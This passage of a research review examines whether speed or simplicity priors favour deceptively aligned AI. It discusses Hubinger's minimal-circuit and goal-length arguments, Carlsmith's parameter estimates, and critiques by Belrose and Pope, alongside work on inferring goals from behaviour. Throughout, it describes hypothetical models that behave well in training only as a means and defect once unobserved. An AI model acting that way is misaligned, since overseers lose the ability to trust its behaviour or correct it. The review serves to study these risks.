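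Much of the disagreement in the comments on that post is about what "search" means. In the post, it means a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. The researcher John Wentworth uses it for any general method of solving problems, including methods that break a problem into parts or draw on analogies. Gaussian elimination evaluates no candidates, so it counts as search only in a broad sense, if at all. The conjecture about circuits is much more plausible in the narrow sense. The broad sense matters more for the extrapolation argument, because a general problem solver can pursue a goal in a new situation whether or not it evaluates candidates.

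Human brains also carry out search under something like a time penalty. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), by Hubinger, observes that they have a huge amount of storage but are slow at long chains of computation, which makes deriving things much harder for them than storing them. People still make plans, so even a strong preference for speed need not eliminate search.

### Would the smallest circuit ask whether to do its task?

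The dispute about circuits began with Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018), which is about programs that perform well only as a means to something else. If someone looks for a program that has made good predictions in the past, they might find one that has a goal of its own and predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. It may stop making accurate predictions when they no longer serve its goal. Christiano was fairly convinced that this is a real problem when one selects programs by length, because length doesn't limit how much they compute, but suspected that it would not arise if one selected only for efficiency.

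If part of a circuit computes whether to predict well and always gets the answer "yes", one can replace that part with a fixed "yes". The new circuit can never get the answer "no", and it makes the same predictions with fewer gates, so the original was not the smallest.

This is a complete proof if the deliberation has its own gates. In a smallest circuit, no gate can have the same output on every input that counts, because replacing it with a constant would make the circuit smaller. But the gates that decide whether to predict well may also help compute the prediction, in which case none of them has to be constant. Christiano notes that in an extreme case the circuit could be scrambled cryptographically, so no efficient procedure could extract the useful part. A general proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it.

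Even if the argument works, it only removes deliberation about whether to do the task. The smallest circuit could still search for how to do it. For example, an agent that heads for a maze's exit as a means to something else may deliberate about whether to do so, but an agent whose terminal goal is the exit has no such deliberation to remove. Christiano's claim is therefore weaker than the conjecture that the smallest circuits never search.

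Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). A deceptive policy there is roughly one that behaves well in training and then harmfully elsewhere, typically because good behaviour was a means of getting through training. Hubinger argues that a penalty on computation may not rule out such a policy, even though the policy has to spend time checking whether training is over. The argument has five steps.

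1. Take a varied set of tasks that come with data to learn from, such as "label this image in the same way as these examples".
2. Suppose that the smallest circuit with a certain average score on these tasks is a learner. Given a task, it searches for a policy that does well on the data and then runs that policy.
3. Suppose that on one of the tasks, the learner finds and runs a deceptive policy.
4. Combine all the tasks into one large task. It begins in one of the original tasks at random, keeps that task's actions and rewards, and never moves to another.
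5. A circuit's score on the large task is its average score on the original ones. The smallest circuit that reaches the required score is therefore the same learner, and it sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

The hoped-for guarantee has a gap, because a small learner need not search for small policies. Hubinger expects fast search methods to favour policies that are easy to specify. A penalty on circuit size could then produce a learner that selects policies by something like description length, the kind of selection that worried Christiano. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation may help but can't be the whole solution.

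Steps 4 and 5 are sound, but a commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is or on the supposition that the circuit is a learner. It works equally well for any other property of a policy, such as turning left at the first junction. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit has that property. The converse is trivial, since a set can contain just one task. So whether smallest circuits can be deceptive is as open for single tasks as for sets of tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general, and said that the account of learning is there to make the suppositions in steps 2 and 3 plausible.

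Another commenter doubted step 2. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write them directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anybody knows how to write. It could contain the right policy for each task. If minimising a circuit removes unnecessary deliberation, it should remove unnecessary learning too.

Hubinger answered that with enough tasks, a learner becomes smaller than a table of answers, just as the searching circuit does with enough mazes. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. If the set of possible functions is large enough, it is hard to see what could do better than gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter accepted that a table would do worse in such cases, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to do better than learning.

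Step 2 requires the learner to be smaller than every other circuit that does the job, not just smaller than a table. Hubinger does not prove that any natural set of tasks meets this condition, and whether one does probably depends on the set. If the answers are unrelated and the data don't reveal them, there is nothing to learn, and the smallest circuit is essentially a table. If the tasks differ in only a few ways, a few built-in heuristics may cover them all. The learner is most likely to be the smallest circuit when each task's data contain a lot of useful information that varies too much to build in. Even then, step 3 depends on which goals are easiest for the learner to specify.

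### Charging for length and time together

Real training processes don't penalise time alone. A good reason not to try is that, as *Musings on the Speed Prior* notes, a strong enough penalty on running time or circuit depth produces a table that memorises everything. A commenter found an exception for depth. A table needs more layers of gates as it grows, so a very easy function, such as returning the last bit of the input, has a shallower circuit than any large table. Hubinger replied that realistic tasks are rarely that easy.

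Weaker time penalties can also harm performance in new situations. Hubinger imagines a program that learns to predict how balls bounce in a box. During training, the balls mostly hit their close neighbours. The simplest program has one rule for a collision between any two balls. A faster program checks only for collisions between neighbours, and its predictions fail once the balls start to mix.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) looks for a balance between a program's length and its running time. It compares an honest program, which stores a goal close to what training rewards, with a deceptive one, which stores a very short goal and works out in every episode that it should do what training rewards for now. The deceptive program may be shorter, but it needs more computation.

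For example, suppose the honest program's goal takes 500 bits, while the deceptive program's goal and the extra instructions for using it take 100. Planning takes each program 1,000 steps, and the deceptive program needs another million to work out what training rewards. If the penalty on a program is its length plus the logarithm of its running time, the deceptive program's penalty is 400 lower for length and only about 10 higher for time. If every step counts in full, its total penalty is nearly a million higher than the honest program's.

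The post also considers a deceptive program that stores both goals and a test for whether training is over, such as checking whether anyone has factored a certain huge number. This program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it ranks lower however bits are weighted against steps.

The post argues that storing a fact usually takes less computation than working it out again, but presents this as an intuition. It proposes starting training with very little computation per action and adding more only until the system performs well. Memory would weaken the effect, because a program that can keep its conclusions from one episode to the next has to work them out only once.

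A commenter objected that the post builds all three programs around a general planner that accepts any goal, when nobody knows how to train a network to have such a planner. The author replied that the argument becomes stronger if the goal is a large collection of heuristics built into the planner, because the goal then takes up more space. But such a system no longer has a short goal, so the original argument for search plus a simple objective doesn't cover it.

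The effect of a time penalty also depends on whether it applies to the longest running time or the average. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022) points out that a limit on the maximum leaves time to spare on easy inputs. If one hard maze requires a million steps, a program can take a million steps on an easy maze too, and use most of them for something other than finding the exit. A penalty on average time discourages this. A limit on circuit size is more like a limit on maximum time, because the gates needed for the hardest input are present for every input. A circuit that learns and runs policies, as in Hubinger's construction, could therefore have plenty of spare capacity on its easier tasks. The post concedes that even the fastest program might misbehave if it solves its task by searching for other programs.

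*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* restates the hope as a conjecture that, for any set of tasks that don't require deception, the program that reaches a given level of performance with the least computation is not deceptive, whether computation is measured by average steps, maximum steps, circuit size or circuit depth. According to the paper, many of the arguments on the subject lack formal proofs, and it is unclear how well they carry over from abstract machines to neural networks. Filan and colleagues' theorems about combined penalties on length and time show how well a predictor based on such a penalty can do on certain efficiently computable sequences and how long its predictions take to compute. They do not show whether the programs it relies on pursue goals.

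## Can simplicity reveal which goal a policy is pursuing?

People usually infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a natural method, listing the goals that would explain the behaviour and choosing the simplest explanation, fails when "simplest" means the shortest description of the planner and the reward function together. If the method worked, it would support claim (b) of the extrapolation argument, that the policy pursues the goal we have in mind.

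The observer is assumed to know the environment and the whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The observer must still split π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Any reward function R is compatible with the policy π, because a planner could output π whatever reward function it receives. Watching an optimal agent in many environments can reduce the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found among reward functions. But if the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, more environments may not help, because a strange enough planner can produce any behaviour from any reward function.

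### Three splits that fit every policy

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy, three absurd splits are almost as short as the shortest one:

- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and outputs π.
- The reward function gives 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for every other action. The planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward and never looks ahead.
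- The reward function gives −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof compares each absurd split with an arbitrary split (p, R) of the same policy.

1. Applying p to R gives π, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where a is the length of the instruction to apply one to the other.
2. Anyone who has π can build each absurd split by adding a short, fixed piece of code. For the greedy planner, this is a loop that tries every action and keeps the best, plus a test of whether an action is the one π would take. So K(absurd split) ≤ K(π) + b.
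3. Therefore K(absurd split) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b. This holds for every split of π, including the shortest.

Both a and b depend on the programming language but not on the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if such operations add at most some small number of bits, c, and the theorem then implies that the absurd splits are within c bits of the minimum. They argue that ordinary languages are reasonable because the operations are so basic, but they don't derive a value for c.

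Every split, including a sensible one, has a mirror image of nearly the same length with exactly the opposite goal. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and inserting the two minus signs takes a few bits. A helper who chose the mirror image by mistake would work against the agent as hard as possible.

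### What the maze agent might want

In the invented figures for the maze agent, the route-finder takes 4,000 bits and the goal takes 12. Suppose also that each minus sign takes 5 bits, a zero reward function takes 5, a greedy planner takes 50, code to turn a policy into a reward function takes 30, and code to turn a policy into a planner takes 20.

| Split of the same policy | Planner | Goal | Total |
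|---|---|---|---|
| A good route-finder that wants to reach the exit | 4,000 | 12 | 4,012 |
| A perfectly bad route-finder that wants to avoid the exit | 4,005 | 17 | 4,022 |
| A planner that ignores its goal, which is empty | 4,032 | 5 | 4,037 |
| A greedy planner that wants to do what the policy does | 50 | 4,042 | 4,092 |
| The greedy split with both signs reversed | 55 | 4,047 | 4,102 |

The totals differ by about 2 per cent, while the length of the goal ranges from 5 bits to 4,047. The ordinary description is the shortest, but only by 10 bits, and a change of programming language could easily reverse the order. A compact policy therefore doesn't imply a compact goal, and this agent can also be described as having no goal.

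All five splits predict the same move on every map, so any of them will do for predicting the current agent. The choice between them matters to someone who plans to change one of the parts. If an engineer installs a better planner without changing the goal, the first split predicts that the agent will still head for the exit, while the second predicts that it will start to avoid the exit. The choice also matters to anyone who wants to help the agent achieve its goal.

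### When running time counts

A speed measure can help expose the absurd splits, depending on how heavily it penalizes computation time. The greedy planner has to compute the reward for each possible action, which means running the whole policy each time. With four possible moves, the maze agent would search the map four times before each move, taking 16,384 steps of computation instead of 4,096. That adds only 2 bits under Kt but 12,288 under KT, three times the length of the policy.

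In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann extend the theorem to Kt and KT. The extension is straightforward for the empty goal, because a planner that ignores its reward function runs the policy once and so takes hardly any longer than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss circuit size, but the same reasoning suggests that counting gates wouldn't help either.

For the two greedy splits, the result also requires that the planner can read the reward function's source code, not just compute its values. The planner checks whether the code has the form "1 for whatever this policy does, 0 otherwise". If so, it runs the policy once and takes the resulting action. If not, it tries every action as before. It always chooses the same actions as the greedy planner, but avoids the repeated searches. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and a planner that can't inspect code would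 still need the extra time.

They also consider limiting the length of only one part, but a limit on the goal still allows the empty goal, and a limit on the planner still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long would exclude all three absurd splits, but a new one could meet this requirement by using the empty goal in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest. They expect similar tricks to work against many other measures but don't prove it.

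### Is the sensible split longer than the minimum?

The theorem shows that the absurd splits are close to the minimum complexity, but it doesn't show how complex the sensible one is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for humans, any split people would endorse is well above the minimum. They give three reasons, which they describe as mostly qualitative.

One reason is that human irrationality is complicated. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning has to specify the size of this effect in every situation, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational after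 hearing an argument. A particular way of splitting a policy into a goal and a planning process therefore contains information about whoever is judging, which isn't in the policy. The last reason is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that extracts goals from behaviour.

A possible objection is that similar reasoning would rule out physics. The history of the universe follows from its laws and initial conditions, but it can also be split in absurd ways. For example, the universe could have begun as a void, with a law that lists everything that happens afterwards. Physicists still make progress by preferring simple laws, presumably because the true laws and initial conditions are the shortest way to write down the history. The absurd versions have to contain the history, so they are slightly longer. Likewise, if the shortest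 program for someone's behaviour consists of their real goals and their real way of thinking, every absurd split contains that program plus some extra code. Pointing out that human irrationality is complicated isn't enough to answer this objection, because human behaviour is complicated as well.

One answer is that a sensible split determines both the behaviour and how far each action falls short of the best one. These shortfalls are a large and complex body of facts, whereas under the absurd splits they are zero everywhere or the same at every step. The sensible split must be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both the behaviour and the shortfalls. Nobody has found a simple way to calculate the shortfalls from the behaviour, and unless one exists, the sensible split is longer than the minimum.

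This answer is suggestive but not a proof, since the shortest program for a person's behaviour might produce the shortfalls as a by-product. The objection seems to hold for the maze agent, because a route-finder plus a cell number may well be the shortest program for its policy. But simplicity gives the wrong answer for the agent that plans well and wants only to stay where it is, because the true split is thousands of bits longer than "never move" with an empty goal. Even where the objection holds, it doesn't rule out the mirror image, which is only a few bits longer.

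### Evidence from inside the agent

An observer who can inspect how an agent works has evidence beyond the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Bob is unlikely to have been dealt the two tens he would need, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding.

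Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a hand of poker. She may want to win money, having judged from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having judged from his manner that he is ahead. The two goals are opposites, but in this hand they lead to the same action. If Alice follows a program, its steps can show which goal she has. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is below a half, she wants to flatter him.

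This works only if the quantities in the program represent what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and the quantities inside a brain or a trained network have no names. One could also watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who interpret such evidence already rely on many assumptions about how humans think.

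### Fixing the planner in advance

The theorem depends on allowing any planner. Suppose the observer of the maze agent assumes a competent route-finder and counts only the length of the goal. "Reach the exit" takes 12 bits, and a goal of doing whatever the policy does takes about 4,000. The empty goal and the goal of avoiding the exit no longer fit the policy, because neither would direct a competent route-finder to the exit. Simplicity can therefore help to choose a goal once the planner is fixed.

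Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative because it concerns what counts as roughly rational and observation alone can't establish it. People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many such assumptions.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a test of whether something is better described as pursuing a goal or as reacting mechanically. A triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis is that the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes a best move, with an unknown error rate. The device hypothesis is that it selects each move from a table, using only its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The two hypotheses start with equal probability, and Bayes' rule updates their probabilities according to how well each predicts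 the triangle's path.

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the agent hypothesis is about 940 times as likely as the device hypothesis. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis is more than 200 million times as likely as the agent hypothesis. A triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall also counts as a device, although one could say it wants to avoid walls.

The result can depend heavily on the assumed planner. On one path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The device hypothesis is about a trillion times as likely if agents never change their goals, but the agent hypothesis is about 700 trillion times as likely if they occasionally do. The path itself does not determine which assumption to make.

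Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every possible program as a device, with shorter programs more probable. A device can then contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a constant number of bits. Including running time in the measure for devices could cause the opposite error. Everything may look like an agent, because running time counts against devices but planning time doesn't count against agents. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of the goal twice.

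A high probability of being an agent doesn't establish claim (a), that the policy pursues a goal instead of storing responses. One of their examples is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without looking ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is a good short summary of this network, although the network only reacts to the current position.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They assume a noisy planner that chooses each action a in situation s with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β sets how reliably it picks better actions. For a single decision with n possible actions, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

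MEG(π, U) = max over β of the average of [ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ],

where π_β is the noisy planner's policy and the average is over what π actually does. The score is how much better the planner predicts the agent than random guessing would. A mouse that goes towards cheese on 80 per cent of occasions, when it can go only left or right, scores 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum.

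A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The measure therefore has the same mirror-image ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. That would resolve the ambiguity by assuming that agents are not systematically bad at getting what they want.

They also have to exclude the goal of doing whatever the policy does. If utility may depend on the actions themselves, every policy that doesn't act at random gets the maximum score for some utility function. They avoid this by measuring only goals about things other than the actions, such as where the agent ends up. They mention that one could instead penalize complicated utility functions, which would work because the planner is already fixed, as it is in the maze.

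Even then, the measure can give the wrong goal a higher score. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching any of several squares and computed its best policy. As they added squares, the score for the true reward fell, because it became easier to reach one by accident. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and a goal of reaching only those explained its path better. An observer who assumed the agent had this narrower goal would mispredict its behaviour if something blocked the nearest squares.

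*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how often two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other, would produce the policy in question. This again requires deciding what goal-directed policies are like. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether external behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since a system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

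### Testing the planner separately

Instead of assuming how well an agent plans, one can try to measure it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. They first tested how accurately each model estimated heights when that was its only task. From this they simulated how tall its towers would be if it made full use of its ability. The score is

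(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers would average 18 if it used its full ability, and its actual towers average 17. Its score is then two thirds. Most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on some tasks. This was often because they took too few measurements when estimating heights was only part of the task.

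This method separates low ability from weak pursuit of a goal, and it gives a negative score to a model that does worse than chance. But the experimenters must supply the goal, so the method can't discover an unknown one. It also assumes that the models try their best in the separate tests, so a model that held back equally in those tests and in the main task would get the maximum score.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a language model's moves in a grid with those of an optimal route-finder, and also examined the model's internal representations. Some grids included a key that opened nothing. The model reached the exit in 98.9 per cent of runs but picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. These moves could be planning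 errors by an agent whose only goal is the exit, or competent planning by an agent that also has the goal of collecting keys. The comparison counts them as errors because it assumes that the exit is the only goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this kind that goal-directedness is a matter of how well a chosen model fits a system, rather than an objective, measurable property. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A measure can compare such goals only if someone has listed them and specified what would satisfy each. The measures can still be useful for prediction, but a high score for one goal provides little information about goals that nobody listed.

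The agent's world model is another unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent plans perfectly and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training, and that the observer knows the agent's utility function. They ask what the agent will do in a new environment.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. The AI then moves to patients who all have good blood pressure because of another drug. The training data can't show how the treatments would have worked for the other 60 per cent if their blood pressure had been good. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on all the training data. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80 per cent,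 so the AI chooses the second. In the other, the first succeeds for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent, so it chooses the first.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action after such a change. This is generally easier if the new conditions were already common in training. Otherwise, even someone who knows both the goal and the planner may be unable to predict what the agent will do.

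## How far does the simplicity of a goal decide between equally capable agents?

An observer who fixes the planner in advance can use simplicity to choose between goals. Training might select between goals in a similar way. If every policy that succeeds in training needs the same world model and the same planner, those parts add the same number of bits to each policy, so a preference for short policies becomes a preference for short goals. Any argument from simplicity to claim (b), that the policy pursues the goal we have in mind, needs a step like this. But according to the best-known analysis of this kind, the shortest goal would often be one that nobody intended.

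### Three agents that differ only in their goals

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, imagines training so varied that an agent can succeed only if it fully understands what its trainers want. If a gold coin always lies at the right-hand edge of the screen, an agent can succeed by going right, so the trainers move the coin until that no longer works. Hubinger describes three kinds of agent that would still succeed:

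- An internally aligned agent has the training objective as its terminal goal, written out in full.
- A corrigibly aligned agent stores a pointer to the objective, such as "whatever this person wants", and uses its world model to find out what that is.
- A deceptively aligned agent has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever, and does what the trainers want only as a means of getting through training.

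The three agents behave identically in training. Hubinger models each as a world model (W), an optimisation procedure or planner (P), and a goal (G), but doubts that real systems will divide neatly into these parts. All three agents have to understand the same world and solve the same tasks, so Hubinger gives them the same world model and planner. K(W) and K(P | W) are then equal for all three, so the upper bounds on their policy lengths can differ only in K(G | W, P), taken for the simplest goal of each kind.

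The internally aligned agent has to store the whole training objective. The corrigibly aligned agent needs a pointer that leads to the right thing in every training situation. Hubinger's example is a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. This pointer is very short, but it fails for a duckling raised by humans, and a more reliable one takes longer to specify. The deceptively aligned agent can have any long-term goal, so its goal needs only as many bits as the shortest one.

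A more complicated training objective therefore lengthens the goals of both aligned agents but not the goal of the deceptive one. Suppose the deceptive agent has the shortest possible long-term goal, which takes 20 bits. If the training objective takes 15 bits, the internally aligned agent has a shorter goal than the deceptive agent. If the objective takes 2,000 bits and the best pointer to it takes 300, the deceptive agent has the shortest goal by 280 bits. So Hubinger is less worried about training on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word of a text.

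Like the deceptive program in the earlier comparison of speed penalties, the deceptive agent has a short goal but takes longer to run. Hubinger still expects training to favour deception, because developers who penalised computation heavily would get models that perform worse on new data. He does not say how large the gap between the agents is. Reversing a gap of ten bits might take only a modest intervention, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different training process.

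### The cost of pointing to a concept

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates that the gap is tiny. He mostly measures an algorithm's simplicity by how many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) a network uses for it, which avoids having to choose a programming language.

Carlsmith begins with the cost of representing a concept such as honesty. Language models with around a trillion parameters seem to represent a great many concepts of this kind. If 10,000 of them together take up at most 1 per cent of the parameters, the average cost of each is at most

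0.01 × 10^12 / 10^4 = 10^6 parameters.

An agent whose goal took one parameter instead of a million would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the network. Honesty could take more parameters than the average, but Carlsmith considers the estimate conservative.

Even a million parameters overstates the saving, because the deceptive agent also needs the concept of honesty to imitate an honest agent reliably. Once the world model contains that concept, the goal only has to point to it, so the relevant quantity is the goal's description length conditional on the world model. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to represent, but an agent that already has both concepts may need no more parameters to pursue one than the other.

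Pointers can still differ in length. Suppose the world model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. In binary, the first position takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. The deceptive agent has an advantage here because it can use whichever suitable goal comes earliest in the list. If the trainers' goal is at position 12,634 and some long-term goal is among the first 100, the aligned agent's pointer takes 14 bits and the deceptive agent's takes at most 7.

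To put an upper limit on this advantage, Carlsmith supposes that the world model contains 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), so 50 bits are enough to give each concept its own label. If the trainers' goal is about as easy to point to as the average concept, and each bit takes one parameter, the aligned agent needs at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

This calculation treats the goal as a single concept. "Follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way" might combine five or ten concepts, which would raise the limit to 250 or 500 bits. The limit would rise further if the concepts in the world model only roughly matched what the trainers wanted, as with the duckling.

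The calculation also assumes that the world model stores the concept. Hubinger points out that a deceptive agent can work out at run time what its trainers want, without storing the answer. The shortest possible world model might contain little more than the laws of physics and derive everything else from them, including people and honesty, extremely slowly. A goal would then have to specify how to find honesty within that computation, which could take far more than 50 bits. Carlsmith's estimate therefore suits networks that store many human concepts better than the shortest possible programs.

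### From a share of capacity to odds

Fifty parameters in a trillion sounds negligible, but whether it is depends on how training responds to length. Suppose training picks each successful policy with a probability proportional to 2^(−length), so that every extra bit halves a policy's chances. If one policy has length S and another is the same except for a goal that is 50 bits longer, the ratio of their probabilities is

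2^(−S) / 2^(−(S + 50)) = 2^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15.

S cancels, so the size of the rest of the network makes no difference. A difference of fifty bits is near the small end of Hubinger's range, but developers would still need about 10^15 training runs to expect a single model with the longer goal, so they could not get one by training many models and keeping the best.

The odds in favour of the shorter goal change a lot if training prefers short policies less strongly. The table gives these odds for different numbers of extra bits needed to halve a policy's chances.

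| Extra bits that halve a policy's chances | Odds for a goal 7 bits shorter | Odds for a goal 50 bits shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 to 1 | 1.1 × 10^15 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 50 | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.005 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that probability is proportional to simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the argument that training favours simplicity because a compact algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which improves performance. If that is the whole explanation, the advantage of a simpler goal should be measured by the share of the model's capacity it frees, because 50 spare parameters in a trillion would hardly help.

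But Carlsmith also mentions evidence that untrained networks with random parameters are more likely to compute simple functions. This preference doesn't depend on whether the spare parameters are useful, so the share of capacity doesn't indicate how strong it is. The reply that the difference is small therefore needs evidence about how steeply training favours brevity.

A very strong preference for short goals would have consequences that people who expect deception don't usually predict. If training selected goals by length alone, an agent trained to collect gold coins should end up with the shortest long-term goal, even if it had nothing to do with its training, such as Carlsmith's example of maximising hydrogen. People more often imagine that the agent would value something like gold. They could argue that concepts that matter in training become easier to specify, but the goal the trainers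 intended matters in training too, so it would get the same advantage.

A strong preference for simpler goals would also weaken the motive for deception. A deceptive agent cooperates partly to protect its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones even when the agent performs perfectly, cooperation can protect only the simplest goal, and an agent with any other goal may have no reason to cooperate.

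### When the planners differ

If the deceptive agent's planner is more than fifty bits (about six characters of text) longer than the aligned agent's, comparing the goals alone gives the wrong ranking. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible, because a deceptive agent has to reason about why cooperation serves its goal and when to stop cooperating, and this reasoning may need extra parameters.

When a questioner suggested that a deceptive model must be more complex, Hubinger answered that it only has to do more computation. A planner that can work out how to get gold coins can also work out that cooperating is the best way to get them. This is a good answer if the planner is completely general. If the planner relies on heuristics, a deceptive agent may need heuristics about trainers and opportunities to escape that an aligned agent could do without.

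The deceptive agent could save time by storing the conclusion that it should do well in training. But Carlsmith notes later in the same work that a stored conclusion may take up the same sort of space as a goal. Training might then keep the conclusion, which produces the good behaviour, and discard the goal that led to it.

Carlsmith also compares the deceptive agent's extra computation with the extra parameters needed to store the aligned agent's longer goal. If a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and the deceptive agent spends 10 of them deciding to cooperate, that is 0.1 per cent of its computation. The aligned agent's longer goal takes up 0.0001 per cent of the network, on a generous estimate of a million parameters. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra computation matters more, although both effects could be too small to notice compared with other factors,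 such as when the developers stop training.

These percentages refer to different resources, so comparing them requires a rate for converting between time and space, and the choice of rate can change which agent is favoured. Under Kt, going from 10,000 steps to 10,010 adds about 0.001 bits, far less than the 50 bits that the deceptive agent's shorter goal saves. Under KT, the ten extra steps add 10, so the deceptive agent's total is still 40 lower. But if each arithmetic operation counts as a step, and the network performs about one operation per parameter, 0.1 per cent of its computation is a billion steps, and KT strongly favours the aligned agent. In a network that always runs for the same number of steps, the extra reasoning might add no time, provided the task leaves some steps to spare.

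Carlsmith expects a deceptive agent to have more trouble telling when it can safely stop cooperating than deciding to cooperate in the first place. He compares the agent to someone planning a crime in a police state where the police constantly set traps. The agent may have to check many times whether it is safe to stop, and each check takes computation away from the task.

Carlsmith's last argument compares two people who stack bricks in the desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the wages to make paperclips. The one who loves the work may do it better, because they have developed tastes and habits that are all about bricks. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this argument, but if it is right, an agent's goal shapes its heuristics, and two agents with different goals won't have the same planner.

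### Is there a separate place for the goal?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea that a network has a "goal slot" whose contents could be replaced while the rest of the network smoothly pursued the new goal. They think a network learns many heuristics that apply in different contexts, and that people may find it useful to describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

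Belrose and Pope argue in part that a goal slot is inefficient, because a planner that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current one and can't use shortcuts that work for only one goal. Developers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable modules, so Belrose and Pope don't expect training to produce such a planner.

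This objection is strongest when training always rewards the same goal. A system that receives a new task with every request needs a planner that accepts many goals. Training a system as a whole also doesn't prevent separate parts from forming, since evolution selected whole animals and they still have hearts and lungs. But the part of the network that holds the current request doesn't have to hold a terminal goal, so a system's ability to follow varied instructions doesn't show that it has the kind of slot Hubinger's comparison requires.

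Belrose and Pope add that a stored objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than get steadily better at avoiding lawsuits. The system arguably does pursue its stored objective, which is a low estimate and not a low risk, but someone who knew only that the objective was short and concerned lawsuits would make bad predictions.

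They also parody the argument from simplicity. By the same reasoning, simplicity should favour a network that memorises its training data, because it can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer. Yet trained networks usually learn patterns that carry over to new data.

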